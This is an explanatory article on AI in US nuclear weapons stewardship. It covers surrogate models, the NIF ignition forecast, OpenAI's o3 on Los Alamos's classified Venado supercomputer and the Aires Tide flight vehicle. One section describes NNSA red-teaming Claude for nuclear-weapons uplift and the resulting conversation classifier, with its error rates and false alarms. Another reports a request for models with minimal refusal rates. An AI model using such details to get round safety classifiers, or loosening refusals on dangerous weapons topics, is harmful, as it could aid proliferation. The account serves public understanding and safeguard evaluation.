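# Should AI be used in nuclear weapons design, simulation and stockpile stewardship?

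## How US warheads are maintained without test explosions, and what machine learning adds

The United States has kept its nuclear warheads in service without a nuclear test explosion since 1992. Scientists at three government laboratories have instead assessed them through computer simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection. In roughly the past ten years, they have also used machine learning in this work.

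How far the laboratories should take AI is in dispute. Officials at the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the laboratories, want to use it both to maintain old warheads and to develop new ones faster. DOE's *AI*, a public summary from June 2025, says that using AI in manufacturing and certification might "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system". The second aim troubles arms-control advocates. *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, argues that the taboo on nuclear testing impedes more advanced warhead designs and so helps to prevent a dangerous competition. On that view, anything that makes designers more confident in an untested warhead also weakens a restraint. The two sides could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether new warheads should be developed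 faster.

This dispute is about using AI to design, simulate and maintain nuclear weapons, which is a separate question from using it in launch decisions. Someone can oppose any role for AI in firing a nuclear weapon and still accept a neural network that looks for flaws in a ceramic part.

### The laboratories and the end of testing

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency within DOE, is responsible for the warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts its fiscal 2027 budget request at $32.80 billion, 29% more than the year before. About 59,000 contractor employees run its eight sites, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California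 design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers the non-nuclear parts, such as batteries, firing sets and safety devices. Four more sites produce and assemble weapons, and the Nevada National Security Site hosts experiments.

Before 1992, a US laboratory with doubts about a warhead could check by exploding one. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests in all. Congress then passed, and President George H. W. Bush signed, the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes as a temporary moratorium on underground tests. A 1963 treaty already barred the country from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The amendment's prohibition was to lapse if a foreign state tested after September 1996, and several have, so the moratorium now continues as a matter of policy. According to GAO, it rests on a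 continuing assessment that the country does not need explosive tests to keep its weapons safe and effective. The laboratories supply the technical evidence for that assessment, so the quality of their methods matters to arms control as well as to the military.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has not taken effect. President Bill Clinton signed it, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. By December 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and the Arms Control Association lists nine that have not: the United States, Russia, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Signatories are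 still legally bound not to act against the treaty's purpose.

Parts of the treaty already work. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report in *Nuclear Testing* (2026) that its network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests. On-site inspections, which might settle a dispute over a very small explosion, cannot begin until the treaty is in force. The major nuclear powers have long suspected one another of carrying out nearly undetectable tests, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026).

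The stockpile stewardship programme replaced nuclear test explosions. It relies on records of past tests, simulations, experiments without a nuclear yield, and inspections of the weapons. GAO describes three types of experiment. Hydrodynamic experiments shock stand-in metals so hard that they begin to flow like liquids. Subcritical experiments use high explosive to compress real plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. High-energy-density experiments use lasers and similar machines to reach the temperatures and pressures of a working weapon in a laboratory.

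Engineers also test the hardware. Sandia National Laboratories' *Labs Accomplishments* (2026) records 32 flight tests of inert weapons in one fiscal year, 14 of them drops of the B61 bomb, and the delivery of more than 18,000 components. If an inspection finds that a part has aged unexpectedly, physicists can simulate the change and estimate whether it matters.

Each experiment covers only part of a detonation. Simulation codes combine the parts, but the full simulation can be checked only against data from nuclear tests, which ended in 1992. More tests would break the moratorium. Most of the arguments about machine learning in this field involve this limit on test data.

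### Margin and uncertainty

Certification is the laboratories' formal judgement that a warhead will work as required. For the nuclear explosive, they use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which compares two numbers. The margin, M, is the distance between the best estimate of some quantity and the value at which the weapon would fail. The uncertainty, U, is how far off that estimate could be. If M/U is well above 1, the weapon should work even if the estimate is too favourable, but confidence falls as the ratio approaches 1.

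An invented example, in arbitrary units, shows how a machine-learning model enters the calculation. Suppose a quantity must reach 100 and the best estimate is 120, so M is 20. If U is 10, the ratio is 2. Now suppose an analyst replaces the slow simulation with a fast approximation that brings an error of 15 of its own, independent of the others. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

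U = √(10² + 15²) ≈ 18, so M/U = 20/18 ≈ 1.1

Most of the confidence in the warhead has gone, even though the warhead itself has not changed. An added error of 3 would have made almost no difference, since U would rise only to 10.4 and the ratio would be 1.9. The result also depends on the errors being independent. If the approximation tended to err in the same direction as everything else, the errors would add directly, U would be 25, and the ratio would fall to 0.8.

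So the approximation is acceptable or dangerous depending on the size of its error and whether anyone can measure that error under the conditions that matter. The arithmetic is easy, but estimating U takes judgement because it has to cover physics that the codes simplify or leave out. U also has to account for the age of inspection data. Sandia National Laboratories recently finished a multiyear effort to include the effect of that age in the uncertainty it reports for each weapon's reliability.

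### Surrogate models

The fast approximation in the example is a surrogate model, a machine-learning model trained on the results of slow physics simulations to estimate new results quickly. Haewon Jeong, who builds surrogate models with Livermore scientists, told UC Santa Barbara that the idea is to skip solving the equations and "learn from data to approximate simulation results" with a fraction of the computing.

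To build a neural network that approximates a simulation, researchers choose which inputs to vary and run the full code thousands of times. They train the network to predict the outputs from the inputs, holding back some runs to test it on cases it hasn't seen. The trained network can then estimate a new case almost instantly. The last step is to compare its estimates with real experiments. This step is easy to skip because a network can match every held-back simulation and still be wrong about what happens in reality.

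A surrogate network runs faster than the simulation whose outputs it is trained on, but it reproduces the simulation's errors. If the code understates some effect, the network will understate it too. Real measurements can correct these errors, but only where measurements exist.

The other weakness is that a network is less reliable far from its training data. It usually interpolates well between training cases, but outside their range no data constrains its predictions. The training cases are also sparse, even when there are thousands of them. A typical Livermore fusion surrogate uses about 30,000 simulations to cover eight inputs, which on a regular grid would allow fewer than four values of each input.

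Analysts use surrogates partly because they need them to estimate U well. To find out how uncertain a prediction is, an analyst has to try far more combinations of inputs than anyone can simulate in full. A surrogate adds an error but makes it possible to calculate the rest of the uncertainty properly. Whether that benefit outweighs the added error depends on the case, and Livermore has published one case in unusual detail.

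### Forecasting the ignition shot

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until it begins to fuse. Livermore uses NIF to study how matter behaves in the conditions of a nuclear explosion. The laboratory defines ignition as getting more fusion energy out than the laser put in. Researchers first achieved this on 5 December 2022, when the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15. A few days earlier, a machine-learning team had shown the laboratory's leaders a forecast for the experiment.

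*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023), a set of workshop slides, describes the team's method. A shot in August 2021 had yielded a record 1.35 megajoules. Livermore then repeated the design several times, with disappointing results that showed it was extremely sensitive to small flaws in the target and the laser pulse. The team used the variation between the shots as data.

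They trained a neural network on about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs that describe ways an implosion can go wrong, such as lopsided pressure, bad timing and unwanted mixing of materials. For each real shot, they then searched for the combinations of flaws that would reproduce what the instruments had measured. The search took around a million evaluations, which only the network could do in reasonable time. The results gave a statistical picture of how NIF shots usually go wrong.

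The December shot had a new design, with a slightly thicker capsule and more laser energy, which the old network did not cover. The team could expect as little as two weeks' notice, too little time to run another 30,000 simulations. Instead, they used transfer learning: they ran a few dozen new simulations at carefully chosen points and adjusted the existing network to fit them. They then fed the usual flaws through the adjusted network and counted how often it predicted more fusion energy than laser energy.

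Before the shot, the model put the chance of ignition at about 50%. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2%, against 17.3% for the 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48% and 7%. The team published the work in *Science* in 2025 with a higher figure, 74%. Gizmodo's report on that paper, *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, says the model combined earlier NIF data, high-fidelity simulations and expert knowledge in a statistical analysis that took more than 30 million processor hours. Kelli Humbird, a co-author, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had moved its result from 50 to 70%. The 74% therefore appears to come from a revised model, so the figure from before the shot is the fair one to judge as a forecast.

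Judged that way, the forecast was good but modest. A 50% forecast that comes true is weak evidence, since a coin toss would have done as well. The result favours Livermore's forecast by about three to one over a forecast of 17%, which assumes the new design was no better than the old one. The size of the yield is stronger evidence, because the team had projected two to three times the 2021 record and the shot delivered 2.3 times. Humbird said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model", and validating it would take later shots. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy matched the predictions, but NIF manages only about ten full-scale shots a year, so the sample is small.

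The simulation codes also limit the predictions. Humbird told Gizmodo that the codes cannot reliably predict everything in an implosion, partly because developers simplify them so that they can run at all. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* (Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, 2023) lists "expert priors" among the things that shape the prediction, so the statistics also depend on expert judgement. A design team under Annie Kritcher created the winning target with conventional simulations. The machine-learning team's role was to estimate how well the target would tolerate ordinary chance variations.

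The case applies only partly to warheads. It shows that a surrogate model corrected with data from real shots can give a realistic probability of success for an untried design. But the correction relied on repeats of a nearly identical full experiment, and another such experiment confirmed the prediction days later. Warhead designers have no such experiments to draw on, and their closest full-scale results are more than thirty years old. Whether anyone could certify a new design on that basis is sharply disputed.

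Livermore is still early in applying AI to weapons. Brad Wallin, who runs its weapons programme, told SIGNAL Media in 2026 that the laboratory was "just jumping into" AI on El Capitan, the supercomputer it moved to classified work in 2025 (*The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*). The gains he cited came from conventional simulation, which runs about 20 times faster on El Capitan than on the previous machine.

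### Inspecting parts, and NNSA's plans

Sandia's uses are more ordinary and easier to check. Smith reported in *Machine Learning (ML) Infrastructure and Applied Research for Nuclear Deterrence* (2019) that the laboratory was moving machine learning from research into the qualification of finished components.

The best-documented example is a component inspection system at Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia makes ceramic components for several weapons, and its inspectors examine every one through a microscope, a skill that takes one to two years to learn. In Sandia's *AI's eyes to help with component inspections*, published in May 2026, the process engineer Jesse Adamczyk describes a system to replace this method. Optical and acoustic machines scan the ceramic billets before anyone spends money turning them into parts. For finished parts, software highlights possible defects on a screen,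 and operators check that these are real and look for any the software missed. Sandia planned to have the system running by early autumn 2026 and hopes to bring it to other NNSA sites.

The operator is the safeguard here, so it depends on the operator staying attentive after months of watching the software get things right. Sandia's announcement includes no miss rate. But an inspector can re-examine the same part, and engineers can test the system on parts with known flaws. This makes the error measurable for this kind of work, so engineers can include it in U with some confidence.

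Another Sandia National Laboratories project, described in *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021), uses a classifier to sort electrical signals collected from weapon parts without destroying them. The researchers separate the classifier's uncertainty into noise, which no amount of data will remove, and uncertainty from the model's shortcomings, which more data or computing could reduce. They can then judge where further testing is worth the money.

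NNSA's plans go well beyond inspection. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), written for the agency's simulation programme by authors from all three laboratories, proposes using AI at every stage of a warhead's life: finding new materials, exploring designs, making and certifying parts, and monitoring the stockpile as it ages. It reports that surrogates have run up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation "with only limited degradation in accuracy", which would let designers explore options that used to require too much computing. It also proposes training large models on classified weapons documents to help trace the causes of defects that inspectors find.

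They hope AI will let engineers "reduce design margins in environmental specifications" before experimental data are available. These margins are allowances for conditions such as heat and vibration, and are separate from the nuclear margins used in certification. For both kinds, a thinner margin is safe only if the prediction behind it is good.

Ahrens and colleagues note that a capable model may need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, while full-scale experiments are few and underground tests limited. The United States has conducted only a little over 1,000 nuclear explosions, spread across many designs. Simulations will have to supply the rest of the data, and a model trained on simulations of nuclear performance can inherit their errors. Part of their answer is to build known physical laws into the models so that a network cannot violate them, which helps with the physics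 that people already understand.

In 2023, before commercial reasoning models reached the laboratories, they wrote that for high-consequence decisions NNSA should restrict AI to validated solutions or keep a human in the loop until researchers have dealt with questions of bias and of how to explain a model's output. This condition is looser than it sounds, because the human in the loop may be a physicist who reruns the full simulation before trusting the surrogate's answer, or one who looks at the answer and finds it plausible.

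## OpenAI's models on the classified Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

In 2023 Ahrens and colleagues proposed that the laboratories train large models on their own classified documents. Two years later Los Alamos took the quicker route of installing a commercial product, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

A physicist can ask a model of this kind to interpret data, write a program or criticise a planned experiment, and it may do one of these well and another badly. Analysts therefore can't measure its error once and add it to U, as they can with a surrogate model, so whoever uses an answer has to check it.

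### From the agreement to classified use

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced the agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI, working with Microsoft, would put its o1 model or a successor on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories to share. OpenAI and Los Alamos had previously worked together on the risks of using generative AI in a working laboratory. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reports that the announcement was made at a Washington meeting between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration. OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with that administration.

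Venado opened in 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia chips, each combining a general-purpose processor with one suited to AI. In its first year it ran unclassified research on materials, disease and the energy grid, which was always meant to be temporary. In January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a secure, classified network. The move was under way by May, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) quoted Mark Chadwick, who directs its simulation and computation work, as saying that it "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI".

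That same month OpenAI's representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of a newer model, o3. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and a large enough computer can run the model. The laboratory's machines are not connected to the internet, so OpenAI could not offer o3 as an online service. The reporter Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published that April.

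On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, by then on the classified network. Scientists use it from their desktops much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at the laboratory, said demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he told Vox. In 2026, marking one year of the partnership, the laboratory reported that use had increased. By then o3 was an old model, and because Venado is isolated, any replacement has to be brought in the same way o3 was.

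Moving Venado to classified work cut off a number of research projects that other scientists had been running on it. This is one reason Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. The new machines will run conventional simulations and "agentic" AI, meaning models that carry out a series of steps themselves, such as writing a program, running it and acting on the result.

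Using AI agents will make it harder to define what counts as having a human in the loop. A scientist using a chatbot at least reads each answer before acting on it. An agent may take fifty steps before anyone checks its work, and a mistake in the third step can affect all the later ones.

### What the models are doing there

Los Alamos lists the study of plutonium ageing among the models' uses. Plutonium changes slowly as it decays, and the laboratories need to know when the change begins to affect a warhead. Los Alamos also lists work on guardrails against biological threats. In the August announcement, Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was using AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better. But she was describing NNSA's AI work as a whole, some of which may involve different software.

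Grider told Vox that scientists using Venado can take a weapon, "give it the disease that we want" and blow it up a thousand different ways. He was describing physics simulation, which the laboratories did long before they had a language model. A reasoning model could help set up the runs, write the code around them or sort through the output, but the simulation code still produces the explosion. Grider, a programmer by career, hopes AI will free his staff from writing code altogether.

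It is also unclear how much of the old test data the model can access. OpenAI finished training o3 before it was brought to the laboratory, although Vox describes the records of past US nuclear tests as training data for AI. The laboratory could train the model further on classified records, or scientists could leave the weights unchanged and supply particular documents with a question. The second approach is easier to check, since a scientist can compare the model's answer with the same documents. Los Alamos has not said publicly which it does. Some of the most sensitive nuclear data is on magnetic tapes that the laboratory keeps off any accessible network, so a model on Venado does not automatically have all of it.

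No public measurement shows how much the models improve weapons work. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said at the August launch that "what once took years could happen in months". NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said Mission and Vision would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". Neither named a task or a baseline, so their claims can't be tested. Heavy use is better evidence, since busy physicists would probably drop a tool that wasted their time. But it shows only that the models are convenient, because people also come to depend on tools that are wrong fairly often when the mistakes are hard to notice.

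Los Alamos could evaluate o3 by giving it old test records whose meaning experts settled long ago, then counting how often its reading matches theirs and how often a scientist working with it catches its errors. The laboratory may have done something like this without publishing the results. Outsiders can judge Livermore's ignition forecast because Livermore published it, but they can't yet judge o3 that way.

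Jason Pruet, who directed the laboratory's National Security AI Office when the laboratory signed the agreement, told its magazine, "The basic problem with this technology is that we don't fully understand it" (Dickman 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*). Nobody could predict what ten times more computing would produce. Pruet took this uncertainty as a reason for the government to study AI closely and adopt it quickly, and said the release of reasoning models made him feel that the laboratory was behind.

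How much the gap in understanding matters depends on how the answers are used. Chemists can make and measure a material that o3 suggests, and a colleague can test its analysis code on a case with a known answer. The risk is greater when the model summarises forty years of inspection reports and the summary goes into an assessment because it reads well and nobody has time to read the reports. An error in that summary would never be included in M/U, because nobody would know about it.

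Scientists who learned by doing the tedious work themselves are best able to catch such errors. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist at the AI office, acknowledged to Vox that AI is taking over work that used to train junior researchers, and said the laboratory must be "intentional" about how it trains the next generation. The problem is worse in weapons than in most fields because everyone who took part in a US nuclear test is now retired or close to it.

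### The laboratory's case, and the objections

Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, argued in January 2025 that the country needed new technology because the threats to it were becoming more complex. In August he said the partnership would help the United States keep its competitive advantage in AI. Robbins expected it to help all three laboratories with their most pressing security problems. These arguments are so general that they would support almost any large computing project.

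Staff who work more closely with the weapons give more definite reasons. Bob Webster, then deputy director for weapons, began working on nuclear tests in the 1980s, when computing was too primitive to replace new data. He told Vox that the laboratory now does calculations he "could only dream of doing" then. His colleagues hold that as long as the country has nuclear weapons, it should make sure they work.

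Mike Lang, who now holds Pruet's old job, wants to go further and improve the weapons, which still use materials the laboratories chose a long time ago. Lang asks whether AI could help find a high explosive that doesn't react when dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals, so that the people handling it are safer. He would also like to make components cheaper and easier to manufacture.

Safer explosives are a good aim even for someone who wants far fewer warheads, because a warhead waiting to be dismantled can still be dropped by accident. Much of the work is easy to check, since chemists can make a small amount of a candidate explosive and test it without any nuclear yield. Checking how it would perform in a warhead is harder. High explosive compresses the plutonium, so a new one changes a part of the weapon that the laboratories can no longer test in full. The safer warhead would differ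 from the version exploded in Nevada, and the laboratories would have to use simulation to assess the difference. Cheaper manufacture raises a different worry for arms-control advocates, because it lowers the cost of building more warheads.

In Pruet's view, companies were so far ahead, and spending so much, that partnership with them was "the only possible path". Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, similarly told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale the laboratory is not in a leadership role. This is a convincing argument for buying a model, but it does not settle what the laboratory should use the model for.

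Pruet also saw dangers in the arrangement, warning that the United States might become "a very different country" if the government left the machines to private industry. Pruet wanted the government to build large computers for public science, as it built particle accelerators after the Second World War. Pruet's example was Venado, which researchers from the University of California and the University of Michigan could use, though it was on a classified network within months.

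Pruet and Lang both dislike the arms-race language that often accompanies such projects. Lang thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or to cast China in the role Germany played in the 1940s. Pruet said that many respected people see enormous risks in AI, and that managing them might require new international agreements. Their views are in tension with Mason's talk of competitive advantage and with the executive order behind the Genesis Mission, which compares that programme to the Manhattan Project.

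The critics in Vox's report are mostly concerned with the site itself. Federal officials recently adopted a plan for a large expansion of Los Alamos that includes another supercomputing complex. Critics say the plan fails to account for the electricity and water the site will use and for the hazardous waste from making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. They also point out that the great majority of the laboratory's budget goes to weapons. Officials reply that its scientists also do a lot of other work, and they showed Keating chemists using AI to design radiation treatments for cancer. Several researchers said AI might help find heat-resistant materials for fusion reactors, which could one day supply clean power.

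The reply describes Los Alamos fairly but is a weak defence of this project. Venado's classified work is on national security, and the move to it interrupted civilian research. Vision may restore some of that capacity when it arrives. Fusion is a hoped-for power source and does not reduce the water the computers use now. Grider told Vox that he had never expected to spend so much of his time thinking about power and water.

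### OpenAI's promise of review

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). It considers the US government a critical partner in its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. It lists six uses for its models at the laboratories, including disease treatment, power grid protection, energy, and fundamental physics. A later paragraph describes nuclear security work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI calls this use "highly consequential" and promises "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

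OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention that Venado would move to a classified network, which Los Alamos said the same day, or that the work could include maintaining or improving US warheads. Someone who believes in deterrence could reply that a reliable arsenal reduces the risk of nuclear war, so OpenAI's wording covers stewardship too. Perhaps OpenAI meant that. But most readers would take the wording to refer to preventing war and guarding loose material, and would be surprised that Lang discusses cheaper weapon components.

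A year later, when OpenAI brought ChatGPT to the Pentagon's internal AI platform, it defended national security work more directly. It wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the country's defenders ought to be able to use the best technology there is, and that with proper safeguards AI can help deter adversaries and prevent conflict. This is a more honest basis for working with a weapons laboratory. It also makes the safeguards more important, because OpenAI now accepts military use and relies on them to limit it.

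The details of the promised review therefore matter, but the January announcement gives no criteria for it. OpenAI staff with security clearances could approve each project in advance, or they could meet laboratory managers twice a year and hear a summary. They might be able to veto a use, or only advise against it. OpenAI later signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE under which follow-on agreements will define and govern future projects. Those agreements could contain real limits, but outsiders can't tell without reading them.

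The way OpenAI delivered the model also weakens its position. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse and cut off a customer. OpenAI can do neither from outside once the weights are on an isolated government machine. It depends on the laboratory and its own cleared staff to learn how the model is used.

A weapons laboratory would be careless to let a supplier read its scientists' questions, because the questions can reveal what the scientists are working on. Sandia runs a separate version of ChatGPT for its employees in its own section of Microsoft's cloud. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* explains that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or the answers. This privacy also makes it impossible for the supplier to check how the scientists use the product.

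NNSA oversees the laboratories, GAO audits NNSA, and congressional committees can ask for classified briefings. For most purposes these checks matter more than OpenAI's, and a defender of the project could reasonably say that an elected government, not a software company, should decide what its weapons scientists work on. That is a good argument for public oversight, but it also implies that OpenAI's review adds little, in which case the company shouldn't offer it as a reassurance.

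Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". It took a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by The Intercept to make this public. The Pentagon and NNSA are separate customers, and nothing in the report shows that Los Alamos asked for the same thing. But a review of use cases ought to cover how readily a model refuses.

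Without revealing any secrets, OpenAI could publish the kinds of work it will not support, who makes the final decision in a disagreement, and whether it has ever rejected a proposal. Until it does, readers have little basis for judging its promise except their trust in the company, which has a commercial interest in approving proposals.

### Anthropic and the nuclear classifier

Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude, began working with NNSA in April 2024 on a different problem, which was whether Claude could help someone outside government build a nuclear weapon. A private company can't easily find this out alone, because most of the people who know which answers would be dangerous aren't allowed to tell it. NNSA staff therefore spent a year trying to get harmful answers from Claude in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025)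 reports that the partners were also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings.

This work produced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that NNSA had written at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations and NNSA could not share secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. NNSA then checked the results against the correct labels. According to Anthropic, the classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones.

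The results are good, but the test was small. Every error was a missed harmful prompt. The errors made up 3.8% of all labels and 5.2% of the labels for harmful prompts, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8/5.2 ≈ 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300 prompts. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 were harmless, and no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

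That matters because nearly all real conversations are innocent. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% and one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics is harmful. Out of a million such conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it raised false alarms over some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as being about current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running.

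NNSA is helping one company keep weapons knowledge from the public while its own laboratories use another company's model for weapons work. These efforts are consistent if the aim is to stop more people and countries from acquiring the bomb. But the safeguard has little use at Los Alamos, where a filter that flagged questions about nuclear weapons would flag routine work. A reviewer there has to judge the purpose of a request, such as whether it concerns maintaining an existing warhead or designing a new one, and purpose is much harder to determine from a single conversation than topic.

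Anthropic's testing method might still be useful there. NNSA and OpenAI could write unclassified, invented requests, some acceptable and some not, and publish how the review would treat each. The examples would reveal nothing about real projects but would give outsiders their first idea of where the limits are.

In early 2026 Anthropic had a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. NNSA is part of DOE, a different department, and Anthropic's relations with DOE continued. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic and OpenAI were both among the companies contributing to the Genesis Mission's research consortium. Contributing to the consortium does not show whether Claude has any part in classified weapons work.

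## Aires Tide: using AI to design weapons hardware faster

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. DOE leads the programme and wants to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and experiments into one system that researchers can use with AI. On 12 February 2026 it published 26 challenges for Genesis to work on, as Zhang reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026). Most concern civilian subjects such as fusion power and the electricity grid.

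Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven Genesis Mission challenges that focus on nuclear weapons and national security. Three are about detecting and responding to nuclear threats. The other four would use AI on the US arsenal: to digitise old test records, fit more experiments into busy facilities, connect warhead design with production, and speed up safety paperwork. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* includes another challenge, on weapons materials, that could easily count as an eighth. It proposes AI agents that invent and test new ways to purify plutonium.

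The programme has since grown. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). The longer list of challenges in the Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Genesis Mission* adds one on designing weapon components and whole weapons, including nuclear ones, in months instead of years. In October DOE announced another $159 million for second-phase projects across the programme (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Brandon Williams told a strategic weapons symposium that NNSA would spend $600 million on AI this year, a little over 2% of its budget, and that all its AI work would now go through Genesis (Williams, 2026, *Remarks at SW21*).

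### What AI designed

NNSA presents Aires Tide as the first tangible result of Genesis. It is an 11-foot-tall, 3D-printed cone that carries sensors but no nuclear explosive. Engineers use vehicles like it to measure the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on the way to its target. Ahrens and colleagues hoped AI would let engineers reduce the environmental margins that account for these conditions. Cheap flight tests could supply the data needed to show whether a smaller margin is safe.

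People made many of the decisions about the vehicle, which Sandia calls "AI-designed". According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026), the team used AI to design the internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power connections, and to help the vehicle cope with heat and stress. Staff at the Livermore laboratory (LLNL) used AI to optimise the payload and also contributed modelling and simulation, according to an overview of AI at the laboratory.

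Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. The team connected an AI model to the laboratories' existing simulation tools. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without heating up in flight. The AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Engineers decided what the structure had to do and judged the options, but no longer had to set up each simulation by hand.

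SIGNAL Media calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", which is almost certainly o3, the model OpenAI delivered to Los Alamos. The team modelled heat flow and vibration on El Capitan, and also used Venado and a specialised AI computer called ANATO. The physics therefore came from conventional simulation, while the language model handled supporting tasks.

*This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes the model as a commercial one with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". So the model's refusals have been adjusted for government work, but Williams doesn't describe what it still refuses.

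Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University, told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers". That description fits Aires Tide well, because engineers were choosing between simulated designs long before they had language models. The main change is that they can now try many more.

Trying more designs has a statistical cost, which an invented example shows. Suppose an AI model tries 100 designs in a simulation. Every design really has a margin of 10, and the simulation's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the winning design will appear to have a margin of about

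10 + 2.5 × 5 = 22.5

which is more than double the real one. It won because the simulation was most wrong about it. Similar designs share many of the same errors, so the effect would usually be smaller in practice, but the way to catch it is to build the chosen design and test it. Sandia can do that with a metal cone. Nobody can do it in full with a new nuclear explosive while the moratorium lasts.

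Lin also warned that many people mistake AI for "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was particularly concerned about people using it to judge whether an attack is under way. Designers would make a similar mistake if they treated the top result of a long search as a measurement.

### The figures for time and cost

In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that the laboratories had developed Aires Tide 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia's dates imply a smaller speedup, of about five times. Its researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and they say this would normally take about two years.

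The drop tests came later, in May. If the usual two years runs to the first flight, it should be compared with about seven and a half months, which makes the project roughly three times faster. NNSA's figure of seven may cover manufacturing alone, but NNSA didn't explain the figure in its announcement.

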